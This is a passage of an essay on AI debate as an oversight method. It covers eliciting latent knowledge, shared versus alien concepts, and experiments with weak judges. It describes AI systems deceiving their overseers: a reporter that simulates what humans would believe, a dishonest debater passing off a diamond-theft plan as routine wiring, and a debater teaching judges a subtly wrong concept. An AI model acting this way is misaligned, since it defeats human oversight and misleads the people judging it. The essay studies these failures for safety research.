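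Christiano and colleagues leave open the possibility that people could match such concepts to their own. They compare the task to receiving the program that simulates our universe, along with software that turns it into video. Working out the program from scratch might take civilisation tens of thousands of years, but people who already had it could watch it run and might, within a few years, recognise which parts correspond to everyday objects. Christiano and colleagues could not say how people would know that they had found the right correspondence. Without a way to check, a search for it may produce a human simulator again.

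### Is the objection only about cost?

A reply posted in 2022 pointed out that the argument against debate concerns how much computing power debate needs, not how reliable it is. In that argument, debate produces honest assistants, but they have too little computing power to keep up with the predictor. A careful developer could give them more, since someone who only wants to keep a diamond safe has no reason to prefer a vault that uses less computing power but loses the diamond. The reply also suggested training the planner by debate, so that two debaters would argue over each proposed sequence of actions and a judge would choose.

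The reply is right that the argument doesn't show that a well-resourced debate would mislead its judge. Even the argument's claim about the resources debate needs is a conjecture. Christiano and colleagues call it plausible and allow that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. They also use an unusually strict standard. One researcher proposes a training method, another looks for any coherent situation in which it would fail, and they reject the method if they find one, however unlikely. By this standard, "debate does not solve ELK" means only that debate could fail in some possible situation.

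However, a developer who had to explain everything might never manage to build as capable a system as one built without that requirement. In a comment on competition between AI developers, Xu compared such gaps to the difference between having only support vector machines, an older machine-learning technique, and having gradient descent, rather than to a tenfold difference in efficiency. A vault's owner can ignore the competition, but a company or an army may not be able to, and Christiano and colleagues expect strong incentives to deploy the more capable system.

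Training the planner by debate doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Suppose one plan uses ordinary locks and stops 90 robbers in 100, and another uses the transistor effect and stops 99. If nobody can explain the effect to the judge, the honest debater can't show that the second plan is better. A cautious judge will choose the locks, which is safe but leaves some of the system's ability unused. If the judge is willing to approve plans without understanding them, the dishonest debater can pass off a plan to steal the diamond as a routine adjustment to the wiring. The honest debater may know what the plan would do but have no way to prove it.

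The case for debate is therefore strongest when explanations take a lot of work but are still feasible, or when people can accept a less capable system. Christiano and colleagues describe a hope of this kind among people optimistic about AI safety. Developers would use debate and similar methods only on weaker systems, which would then help solve the problem before anyone had to rely on superintelligent ones.

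### A true answer with no argument to follow

In a forum exchange about ELK, Alex Ray suggested adding two AI debaters to the vault example, one arguing that people should approve a plan and the other that they should reject it. Anyone can understand the important fact, that the diamond is gone, so Ray didn't see why debate would fail to reveal it.

Xu replied that ELK is indeed meant to elicit a kind of knowledge that debate can't really handle. The predictor's Bayes net may work "just because", with no simpler reason. An argument that the diamond is in the room would then have to show both that the net describes reality well and that it implies the diamond is there. Xu called this "obfuscated" knowledge. Unlike an obfuscated argument, it leads to a true conclusion, but the judge still can't feasibly check the reasoning.

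Suppose Alice says that the diamond is present only when variables 38 and 187 in the predictor are equal, and that it is gone because they differ. Bob says that the right variables are 38 and 212, which are equal, so the diamond is there. If both rules fit every case the judge has been able to check, the judge can compare the numbers and still not know whom to believe. As Xu put it in terms of complexity theory, a person's verdict may depend on a polynomial-sized fragment of an exponentially large computation. There may be no polynomial-sized proof that it is the right fragment, and other fragments would lead to a different verdict.

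Ray then asked whether ELK would count as solved if the model showed people any fragment that led them to the correct verdict, even an irrelevant one. Xu said no, because people choose which fragments to ask about, and the model should report what they really were "instead of inventing something else". Ray had assumed that the system would choose the fragments, and accepted this answer.

Debaters choose what to show the judge and are rewarded for persuading, whereas an honest reporter answers the question it is asked, even if it cannot justify the answer. Xu did not prove that debate must fail here, and a debater may sometimes find independent evidence that the judge can check. But if the answer can only be found using the predictor's own variables, the judge needs a reason to trust their translation into human concepts.

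A solution to ELK could provide that reason. Christiano and colleagues imagine two powerful AI systems debating which of two people to trust with a decision. Each debater would support its predictions by questioning a trusted reporter, whose answers would serve as the leaf claims. The judge could then use knowledge that neither debater could justify in human terms.

### Prizes and a theorem

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose training methods for ELK. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome all the counterexamples the center had already published. The center found a new counterexample to each main family of winning proposals, so none was a full solution.

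One winning idea was to penalise sudden changes in the reporter's answers. For example, in a series of robberies, the screen might go up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until in the tenth robbery it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth robberies, while the human simulator reports a theft in the ninth and says the diamond is safe in the tenth. But an honest reporter's answers could also change suddenly if the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, because adding the word "not" would barely change the predictor's internal state but would greatly change what that state means.

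Many entrants suggested using AI assistants or debates to expose the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center answered that its human simulator already represents people with the best such help, including assistants trained by people who had help from earlier assistants. It conceded that simulating these people might be too slow or complex for training to favour, or that people with this much help might be right about everything. Either would make the approach work, but nobody had shown either to be true.

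In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later stated part of the problem mathematically. They represent the world, the AI system's answers and its rewards in a diagram of causes and effects. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. In one of their examples, a system answers questions about weather reports that record temperature, rainfall and wind. Developers can check its answers about rainfall against the reports, but the reports don't mention sunshine, so no reward can depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

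Friedl and colleagues' first result on dishonesty concerns an evaluator whose mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern. Suppose the evaluator is wrong about 10 of 1,000 questions, always for the same reason. A system that knows all the answers and reports them honestly scores 990 points, while one that predicts the evaluator's verdicts scores all 1,000. They prove that every system that performs optimally under this reward, in training and in new conditions, is dishonest and gives the answers the evaluator would give.

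The main theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. An engineer might label every program in the training set correctly and still miss a subtle bug in a later one. If the training method could return any system that performs optimally in training, it may return one that predicts the engineer's verdict rather than one that answers honestly.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that such a method can't guarantee honesty, but not how often the method would fail. It also doesn't cover methods that favour some systems over others for reasons beyond their performance, such as simplicity or what researchers find inside the network. Ordinary training may favour some systems in this way without anyone intending it. For debate, the theorem means that better verdicts during training don't guarantee honesty if some kind of tampering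 would still deceive the judge later.

Friedl and colleagues obtain these results while assuming that the developers and the AI system describe the world with the same variables. A model can therefore learn to say what its evaluator would believe even when it has no concepts that people lack. Ontology mismatch is an additional problem.

ELK remains unsolved as Christiano and colleagues posed it. They had hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, and Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution is possible. Friedl and colleagues don't offer a solution, but they call for formal proposals and practical work, including tests on models with hidden knowledge and tools that read a model's internal state. They also ask what an honest answer would be when a human question matches nothing in the model's picture of the world, which their own definition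 of honesty can't settle.

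## Are AI concepts beyond human reach, or can people learn them?

The transistor attack and the predictor whose variables match no human word are both thought experiments. How often debate would run into such cases depends on which concepts AI systems acquire. If they mostly use the same concepts as people, ontology mismatch will be rare. If they don't, people may still be able to learn the new concepts, and a judge who has learned a concept can assess arguments that use it.

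### Why different learners might share concepts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth is the best-known defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the structure of the world, more than the design of the learner, determines which concepts are useful, so very different systems should learn many of the same ones. For example, a dog's ears, bark and gait go together, so any system that has to predict one of them from the others will benefit from a concept much like "dog".

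*Natural Latents* (2025) puts part of this idea into mathematics. A latent is a variable that isn't observed directly but that a model uses to explain what is observed. Suppose two photocopies of a letter have different smudges but are both legible. The text of the letter is a latent that meets two conditions. Either copy is enough to work out the text, and once the text is known, one copy gives no further information about the other, because the smudges are unrelated. A latent that meets both conditions is called natural.

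Suppose a second agent makes the same predictions about the copies but explains them with a different variable, M, that also accounts for every connection between them, so that the copies are independent of each other once M is fixed. The same text can still be read from either copy. Two independent quantities can agree every time only if neither varies, so fixing M must also fix the text. The text can therefore be computed from M, however strange M is, and a translation between the two agents' concepts exists.

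*Natural Latents* shows that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for such a guarantee. It also gives reasons to expect real systems to use natural latents. Because they are the smallest variables that carry all the information one observation gives about another, they suit a system with limited capacity. They can also still be recovered if any single observation is lost, which helps a system with unreliable inputs. By the same reasoning, a scientist who sticks to natural latents can be sure that the old terms will still translate into those of a better theory that explains the same observations with new variables.

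The guarantee doesn't solve ontology identification, because it establishes that a translation exists but not how to find it. It also covers only facts that leave traces in more than one place. For example, a single altered bit in a vault camera's memory is not a natural latent, though the vault's owner may badly need to know about it.

Some experimental evidence also supports convergence. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues compared networks by which items in a collection each one represents as similar. More capable language models agreed more closely with vision models, even though the language models had learned from text and the vision models from pictures. The agreement was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale with a maximum of 1. In chess, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned purely by playing against itself, yet researchers later found human chess concepts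 in its network.

### Why they might not

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives several reasons to expect AI concepts to differ from human ones. The world can be divided up in many ways, and human concepts partly reflect human needs and brains. Other concepts may predict better. If the truth is very strange, a system that models the world more accurately will move further from everyday ideas. New concepts take effort that some tasks don't warrant. Aiming a cannon, for example, doesn't require quantum mechanics. But new concepts can also save effort, as when a mathematician recognises that a hard problem is a case of one already solved.

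According to the essay, the answer probably depends on the subject. Physicists have replaced most of the concepts the ancient Greeks used for matter and motion, while the concept of a dog has barely changed, perhaps because there is no better way to pick out dogs. On this view, alien concepts are unlikely for everyday objects but very likely in theoretical physics and mathematics. AI systems would probably also invent specialised concepts for particular tasks, much as people group certain pieces of wood as "pawns" only because the grouping matters in a game.

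People and networks can apply the same label based on different evidence, even for everyday objects. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues made changes to photographs that people couldn't see but that caused a trained network to misclassify them, for example by labelling a dog as a cat. They labelled each altered photograph with the network's mistaken answer, so the labels looked wrong to people, and trained a new network on these photographs alone. The new network still classified unaltered photographs correctly far more often than chance. The changes must have contained real information about what cats look like, in a form that people can't see.

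These were image classifiers, which will use any pattern that helps. A more capable system might rely more on ears and fur. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a shared concept from agreement on ordinary cases. The same problem arose with the two reporters in the vault.

The essay suggests that alien concepts would probably prevent people from reading a model's internals but might be less of a problem for debate. This seems right when the debaters can find an argument that avoids the concept, but otherwise the judge has to learn it.

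### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people can learn such concepts. They looked for concepts that are in a machine's knowledge (M) but missing from human knowledge (H). AlphaZero suits this purpose because it plays far better than any person and learned without human games. Some of its strength comes from computing power, but Schut and colleagues were interested in the rest, which might come from new knowledge or new ways of reasoning with old knowledge.

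AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible lines of play. For each position, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights on those numbers, so that the weighted sum measures how strongly the concept is present. To find a concept, they looked for weights that gave AlphaZero's chosen line of play a higher score than weaker lines its search had considered.

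Many sets of weights would do this, so they picked the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This leaves most weights at zero and removes irrelevant information. For instance, if a layer had only three numbers, and these were 2, 5 and 1 for the chosen line and 2, 3 and 1 for the rejected one, only the second would receive any weight.

The concepts then had to pass two tests. To test for novelty, the researchers ran AlphaZero's own games and human games through the network. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in the network's representation of AlphaZero's games but not in its representation of the human games. The human games were more varied as sequences of positions, so a lack of variety doesn't explain the missing information. To test for teachability, the researchers took a second network that lacked the concept, trained it on positions that illustrated the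 concept, and checked whether this improved its performance on a related task.

Finally, they turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters, including former world champions. The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves unaided. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated each concept, and tried again. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after this instruction.

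In one of the positions, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and keep attacking on the king's side. AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 and regroups on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Schut and colleagues found that many of the concepts similarly combined ideas that chess players already have, but in ways that go against the usual principles. They suspect that human players learn early on which ideas belong in which positions, and that AlphaZero has no such habits.

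This is the most direct evidence that people can learn something from a superhuman system that the system did not learn from people, but it is weaker evidence about concepts in general. With only four participants, practice at unusual puzzles could account for part of the improvement. The grandmasters were also about as close to AlphaZero's level as any human can be. Schut and colleagues picked them partly for that reason, since people learn best when new material is just beyond what they can already do. An average club player might have learned nothing from the same lesson, and a debate judge may be further from the debaters in ability than a club player is from a grandmaster.

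The study can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable, because its teachability test removed every concept that a second network couldn't learn. The method would also miss any concept that a weighted sum can't capture.

The study also measured agreement with AlphaZero, so a grandmaster who had learned one of its mistakes would still have scored well. That risk is small in chess, because AlphaZero is known to be strong and was not trained to mislead people. In a debate, the judge would be learning from two AIs, one of which is trying to win by defending a wrong answer.

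### New words and readable neurons

The grandmasters learned from examples, without names for what they were learning. Schut and colleagues suggest that people may eventually need new language to talk about what machines know. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues tried adding words to a language model. A model represents each word as a list of numbers. They invented a word and trained only its numbers on examples of a concept. A user could then use the word to ask for answers that fit the concept. In a simpler version, the researchers told a model that they were teaching it a new word and showed it ten examples.

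They then asked the model to explain the new word, in one case with a survey of 12 questions. To check an explanation, they gave it to the model in place of the word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. Some explanations worked even though they made little sense to people and seemed unrelated to the word. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms.

The method could be useful in debate, where a short name for a complicated idea would save a great deal of argument. But most of the concepts in the experiments were already familiar to people, such as flattery, wrong answers and short answers, so the results were easy to check but don't show whether a person could learn an unfamiliar concept this way. The machine-only synonyms are also a reason for caution, because if a debater defines its terms in words that mean one thing to the judge and have another effect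 on models, the judge may wrongly believe they have understood the definition.

Other researchers look inside the network. They have usually thought that a typical neuron, one of the network's basic units, responds to several unrelated things, so nobody can say what it stands for. One remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the neurons' activity as a larger number of features, only a few of which are active at once. In one small language model, this turned a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

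A language model's neurons may be easier to interpret than people had thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. They used this to trace which neurons cause particular behaviours.

Readable features and neurons are evidence against the most pessimistic view, that a model's workings contain nothing people would recognise as a concept. They would also help in a debate, because a judge can test a claim such as "this neuron responds to legal language" with a few examples. However, language models learn from human writing, which makes them unusually likely to acquire human concepts. A model trained on protein structures or sensor readings might be much harder to interpret.

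Researchers may also understand each part of a model without understanding what the model has learned. If they could label every neuron in one layer of the model that predicts which hospital patients will get worse overnight, with names such as "low sodium", "over 70" and "recent surgery", the prediction could still depend on a combination of thousands of these neurons, each with its own weight. No doctor may be able to say what that combination means or why it works. Even counting only pairs, a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million combinations.

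Labels can also be misleading, as when someone labels a snow detector a "husky detector". And any neurons that people can't label may be the ones that detect something no human concept describes.

### A proof that people could trust before they understood it

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers mathematics the most likely field for new concepts, and in October 2026 mathematicians received many at once. The results that OpenAI released on 6 October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls an iconic question in computational complexity.

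The conjecture concerns a puzzle in which every town on a map must be given one of a fixed set of colours. Each road has a rule that, for each colour at one end, allows exactly one colour at the other. If all the rules can be satisfied together, the puzzle is easy, because choosing a colour for one town determines the colours of all the towns connected to it, and there are only a few colours to try. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes extremely hard when a few rules have to be broken. Under his conjecture, given enough colours, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even to tell a map on which 99 per cent of the rules can be satisfied from one on which at most 1 per cent can.

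OpenAI's proof came with a version in Lean, so a computer could check every step. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), quoted her first reactions the next day in *The Mathocalypse*. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI system, and described its central construction as a completely new and bizarre code, "some alien craziness". As far as Aaronson could tell, humans had so far understood hardly any of the proofs in the release.

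People could trust the result at this point because Lean had checked the argument, but they still had to make sure that the Lean version stated the right theorem. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that bugs in Lean are less of a danger than a mistake in translating a theorem into Lean, which would lead the computer to verify something other than what people intended. A mathematician who knows the conjecture can check the translated statement without following the proof. In debate terms, that statement is a leaf claim that stands in for a 475-file argument.

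The construction was less alien than it first appeared. For *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) used AI systems to separate new devices from familiar ones in 38 of the 372 groups of results. The new device in this proof is a way of encoding an answer, together with carefully designed random noise. The noise hardly ever changes the message that an honest encoding carries, but it disturbs simple linear patterns often enough for an existing theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra to apply unchanged. In 2018, three other researchers tried to reach the same goal with more complicated tests but could not make them fit together. OpenAI's proof keeps the simpler test and changes the noise.

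Experts also came to understand the proof fairly quickly. By 18 October, Gasarch's co-blogger Lance Fortnow had got Claude, Anthropic's model, to write a more readable version. By 30 October, Moshkovitz had spent several weeks doing almost nothing but studying the proof with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and others, and Aaronson (2026) had announced her talk on it in *Podcast about the Topic*. Within about three and a half weeks, a leading expert could lecture on a construction that had seemed alien to her. Simplifying it and explaining it to a wider audience will take longer.

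Long before AI, people could check a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student on an early manuscript by Håstad until he felt that he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof. He gave up trying to fully understand some other famous theorems and accepted them on trust.

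The example supports a fairly hopeful view of human learning, but the conditions were unusually good. The learners included the person who had posed the problem, they had AI systems to help them, and they knew in advance that the proof was correct. The new code also stayed within human language, because everything in Lean must be built from definitions that people wrote. Outside mathematics, a judge seldom has a Lean certificate to rely on while learning.

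A proof can also be out of reach because of its length. In November, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Someone who read a line every second without stopping would need more than six months to finish. Mathematicians may well extract the main ideas much sooner, but they will have to do so without reading the whole proof.

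### Could a concept be unlearnable in principle?

All these examples involve concepts that people did learn, or plausibly could. The philosopher Donald Davidson questioned whether the idea of concepts people could not learn makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he considered the claim that some beings might think in a scheme of concepts completely different from ours, which he took to mean that they would have a language nobody could translate into ours.

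But Davidson argued that treating noises as language means treating them as sentences that are mostly true. People understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true by translating it. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. If none of these beings' noises can be translated, there is no basis for claiming that they are true sentences in another scheme, or that the beings have a language at all.

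Davidson also rejected the more modest idea that a conceptual scheme could be partly untranslatable. Suppose a speaker calls a whale a "fish". The speaker may have a different concept of fish, or may share our concept and have a false belief about whales. To decide, an interpreter has to assume that the speaker agrees with us about most other things, and even then there may be no fact that settles which description is right. Davidson concluded that we can't make clear sense of the idea that someone has different concepts rather than different beliefs.

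Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining a population whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They have a language and know a good deal about the world, but none of them could ever understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. If one of them worked out Davidson's argument, they might wrongly conclude that no truth lies beyond what their language could express. Nagel saw no reason why other beings could not understand things that we never could, just as we understand things that these people never could.

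Nagel's reply is persuasive about what is possible. Talk of mortgages is meaningful even though a dog has no way to translate it. Davidson's argument is still useful for thinking about debate, because it suggests that a debater who argues fluently in English must share many concepts and beliefs with its judge, or the judge could not interpret it. But his argument is about language, and a model's predictions may rely on more than the model can put into words. Davidson could deny that a predictor's variables are concepts at all, but this wouldn't help the vault's owner if one of them determined whether the diamond was safe.

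Every variable in a neural network has a translation in a weak sense, because someone could write down the calculation that produces it. But if the calculation involves a billion numbers, reading them at one per second would take almost 32 years, and nobody would understand the variable afterward. Whether people can learn a concept therefore depends on whether it has a shorter description or a good set of examples, and on how much a human mind can hold. Proving that a concept is unlearnable would be hard, because if an attempt to teach it failed, the teaching might have been at fault.

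### Learnable, but not in time to judge

For debate, a concept that takes ten years to learn poses nearly the same problem as one that people can't learn at all. Someone in 1800 could have become an electrical engineer, given enough time. Moshkovitz and her colleagues needed weeks for one proof, even though they had worked in the field for years.

The delay matters less when the same concept comes up often. Suppose that training requires 1,000 verdicts from people and that learning a concept takes a judge three weeks. A single judge would spend almost 58 years learning if every debate involved a different concept, but only three weeks if they all involved the same one. Concepts with many uses, such as energy in physics, are therefore worth teaching to judges in advance, while concepts that matter for only one question may never be worth the effort. Training another model to imitate the judges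 doesn't avoid the delay, because that training needs verdicts from people who have learned the concepts.

AI systems can make teaching faster, as Claude did by rewriting the Unique Games proof. In a debate, though, the AI teaching the judge is also trying to win. A dishonest debater can teach a slightly wrong version of a concept that fits every example the judge has seen, and the judge, as a beginner, will struggle to notice. The honest debater's best response is to present a case where the two versions lead to different answers and the judge can find out which is right. In chess, the debaters can play the position out. If the concept is for predicting the effects of a policy that no country has tried, the honest debater may have no such case to present.

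## What have experiments with less knowledgeable judges shown?

Most debate experiments create just one of the five gaps, missing information, because the experimenter only has to hide something from the judge. Irving and colleagues did this in 2018 with pictures of handwritten digits.

### Pixels and quotations

Two debaters saw a picture of a digit from 0 to 9, but the judge, a small neural network, did not. Each debater named a digit. They then took turns revealing one bright pixel at a time until the judge had six. The judge decided which of the two digits fitted those pixels better. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake them.

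Given six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits. When debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of the pictures. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. The test was strict for the honest debater, because a picture counted as a win only if it beat all nine wrong digits, each in a separate game.

The dishonest debater did much better when it didn't have to name its digit in advance, because it could then win with any wrong digit that the revealed pixels came to resemble. The honest debater's share of wins fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

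Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 could easily pass for an 8 because the debaters could show only bright pixels, so the honest debater couldn't point to the decisive evidence, the dark gap where an 8 would have a stroke. Similarly, a model may know an answer that it can't put into terms the judge can assess.

A search program chose each pixel for both debaters after testing 10,000 continuations on the judge itself, so the results approximate the best possible play. They don't show what training would produce, because neither debater had learned to play the game.

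Irving and colleagues also tried an informal version with people, in which the judge had to decide whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel. If the honest debater said that a certain spot was the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, but would then have to explain why there was no green just above or below it. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew the game.

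*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to science-fiction stories instead of pictures. Two copies of a language model read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debate, which lasted three rounds with at most 150 words per speech. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text word for word. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single model that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

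| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

Human judges had a good sense of when they were right. After reading a debate, they were at least 75 per cent confident on 65 per cent of questions, and they answered 94 per cent of those correctly. When they were wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had made a weak case by choosing poor quotations.

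Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating several versions of each speech and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. This supports the central claim of the 2018 proposal, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least where the truth is written down in a text that both sides can quote.

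A verified quotation is a very good way to give a judge missing facts. If the question is why a captain turned back, and a debater quotes a line about an empty fuel tank, the judge already has the concepts needed to use that fact. But suppose a debater's only evidence were that variable 38 in its network had the value 0.7. A program could verify that number just as easily, but it wouldn't help the judge understand the answer. Judges in the reading tests were never in that position, because the stories were written for people.

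The results also depend on the verification. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), which used debates about images with a judge that couldn't see them, similarly warns that an eloquent model can mislead the judge by describing things that aren't in the picture. Khan and colleagues add that stronger models may have "parametric knowledge", which is stored in the network's weights and is hard to cite or verify with any tool. The intuition about hospital patients is this kind of knowledge.

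### When the judge can see everything

Hiding a story from the judge doesn't imitate a difference in ability well. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore included mathematics, programming, logic and science tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model. The difficulty for the judge in these tasks is mostly the length of the reasoning, because a solution to a mathematics problem consists of steps that the judge could check in principle. Some of the science questions also involve specialist concepts that a judge could learn.

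The experiments used nine tasks with 128 questions each, and Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters. Debate beat consultancy both on tasks with an article hidden from the judge and on those without. A fairer test compares debate with the judge answering the question alone. On the hidden-article tasks, every judge except Gemma7B, the weakest model, did better with a debate than alone. Every judge, including Gemma7B, did best when it could read the article itself.

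The benefit almost disappeared on text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. Of the two mid-strength judges, GPT-3.5 was somewhat more accurate with a debate than alone, while the difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 was too small to distinguish from chance. Gemma 7B did worse with a debate, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged debates between copies of itself. Extra rounds made no significant difference on any type of task, although the theory relies on debaters narrowing their dispute round by round.

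Debate had a clearer advantage when a model could choose which answer to defend. A consultant that had chosen the wrong answer convinced the judge about as often as one that had chosen the right answer. When the model faced an opponent, the judge noticed its mistakes far more often but also rejected a few more correct answers. This tradeoff is good for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

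Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges lacked practice, because developers train models to answer questions but seldom to assess debates. The debaters were also models trained to be honest, which may have made them bad at lying. The small gains are therefore weak evidence against debate, but they do suggest that much of its success in the reading tests came from debaters supplying facts.

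### A threshold for judges

More recent models have produced better results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, tested debate on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about inferring rules from coloured grids. In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added competition mathematics. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A second copy of it, the critic, decided whether to agree and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so the gap was again mainly in the length of the reasoning.

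The measure was macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions and so penalises judges that approve everything. If 61 per cent of the solutions are correct, such a judge is right 61 per cent of the time but scores only 38 out of 100. The table gives the scores when the judge saw only the solution, when the proposer also argued for it (consultancy), and when a critic took part.

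| Subject | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
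| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

Debate significantly outperformed consultancy in five of the eight rows. In mathematics, part of that advantage arose because consultancy did so badly. The gpt-oss judge scored no better with a debate than with the solution alone, so in that case the critic mostly undid the harm from the proposer's advocacy. The gains on puzzles and for the larger Qwen models are more convincing, because judges there also did clearly better with a debate than with the solution alone.

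Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only judges above a capability threshold, which varies by subject. Judges above the threshold check the critic's objections, while those below it summarise what both sides said and make elementary arithmetic mistakes when they do try to check. In a sample of correct verdicts on programming problems, the gpt-oss judge checked the solution for itself in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. The three judges that benefited most from debate checked in at least 91 per cent of cases with a critic.

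The threshold depends on more than how well the judge can do the task. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles alone but benefited greatly from debate, while Qwen3-4B could solve 52 per cent of the programming problems and gained nothing. Debate may also have failed because the critic had nothing useful to add. In the two unsuccessful programming pairs, the critics were hardly better than their judges at recognising correct solutions. The experiments include too few pairs of models to distinguish this explanation from the judge's failure to check.

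A judge can assess answers it could rarely have found itself, which is encouraging given the objection to debate. Irving and colleagues had expected a threshold of judge ability beyond which the debaters' ability would be practically the only limit, but they didn't know whether people are above it. The successful judges, however, could check a particular kind of claim. In programming, a critic might name an input for which the program gives the wrong output, and the judge could work through the program on that input. In the puzzles, the critic might point to a grid that the proposer's rule doesn't fit.

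A more capable judge can check longer and harder claims of this kind, and may learn a missing concept faster. It still can't check a hunch whose only support is a million forgotten examples. Even if a judge is capable enough to check claims about computer programs, that is no reason to think it can check hunches about patients, which perhaps no judge can check, however capable.

Another question is how well debate works as debaters improve but human judges do not. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports debates on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, in which more capable judges did better and, reassuringly, more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. But a person could understand the TruthfulQA questions, and the paper also reports that every oversight method it tested, including debate, succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

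### Checking the critic or trusting it

Some of the improvement may have come from judges trusting the critic. The larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 (roughly, it recognised seven cases in eight) when the critic was right about a programming or mathematics solution, but 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of the drop is because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably often accepting the critic's opinion without checking it. In the successful pairs on programming and puzzles, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's.

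A judge who trusts the critic can benefit from its intuition as well as its arguments, since a good critic's "this looks wrong to me" is useful information. This works only if the critic is trying to be right. If it wins by discrediting every solution, its unsupported opinion is useless. In these experiments, the critic was free to agree with the proposer and had no reward for misleading anyone. A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected in the comments that this was "a scaffolded grader", not adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial and plan to test both adversarial and non-adversarial forms under training.

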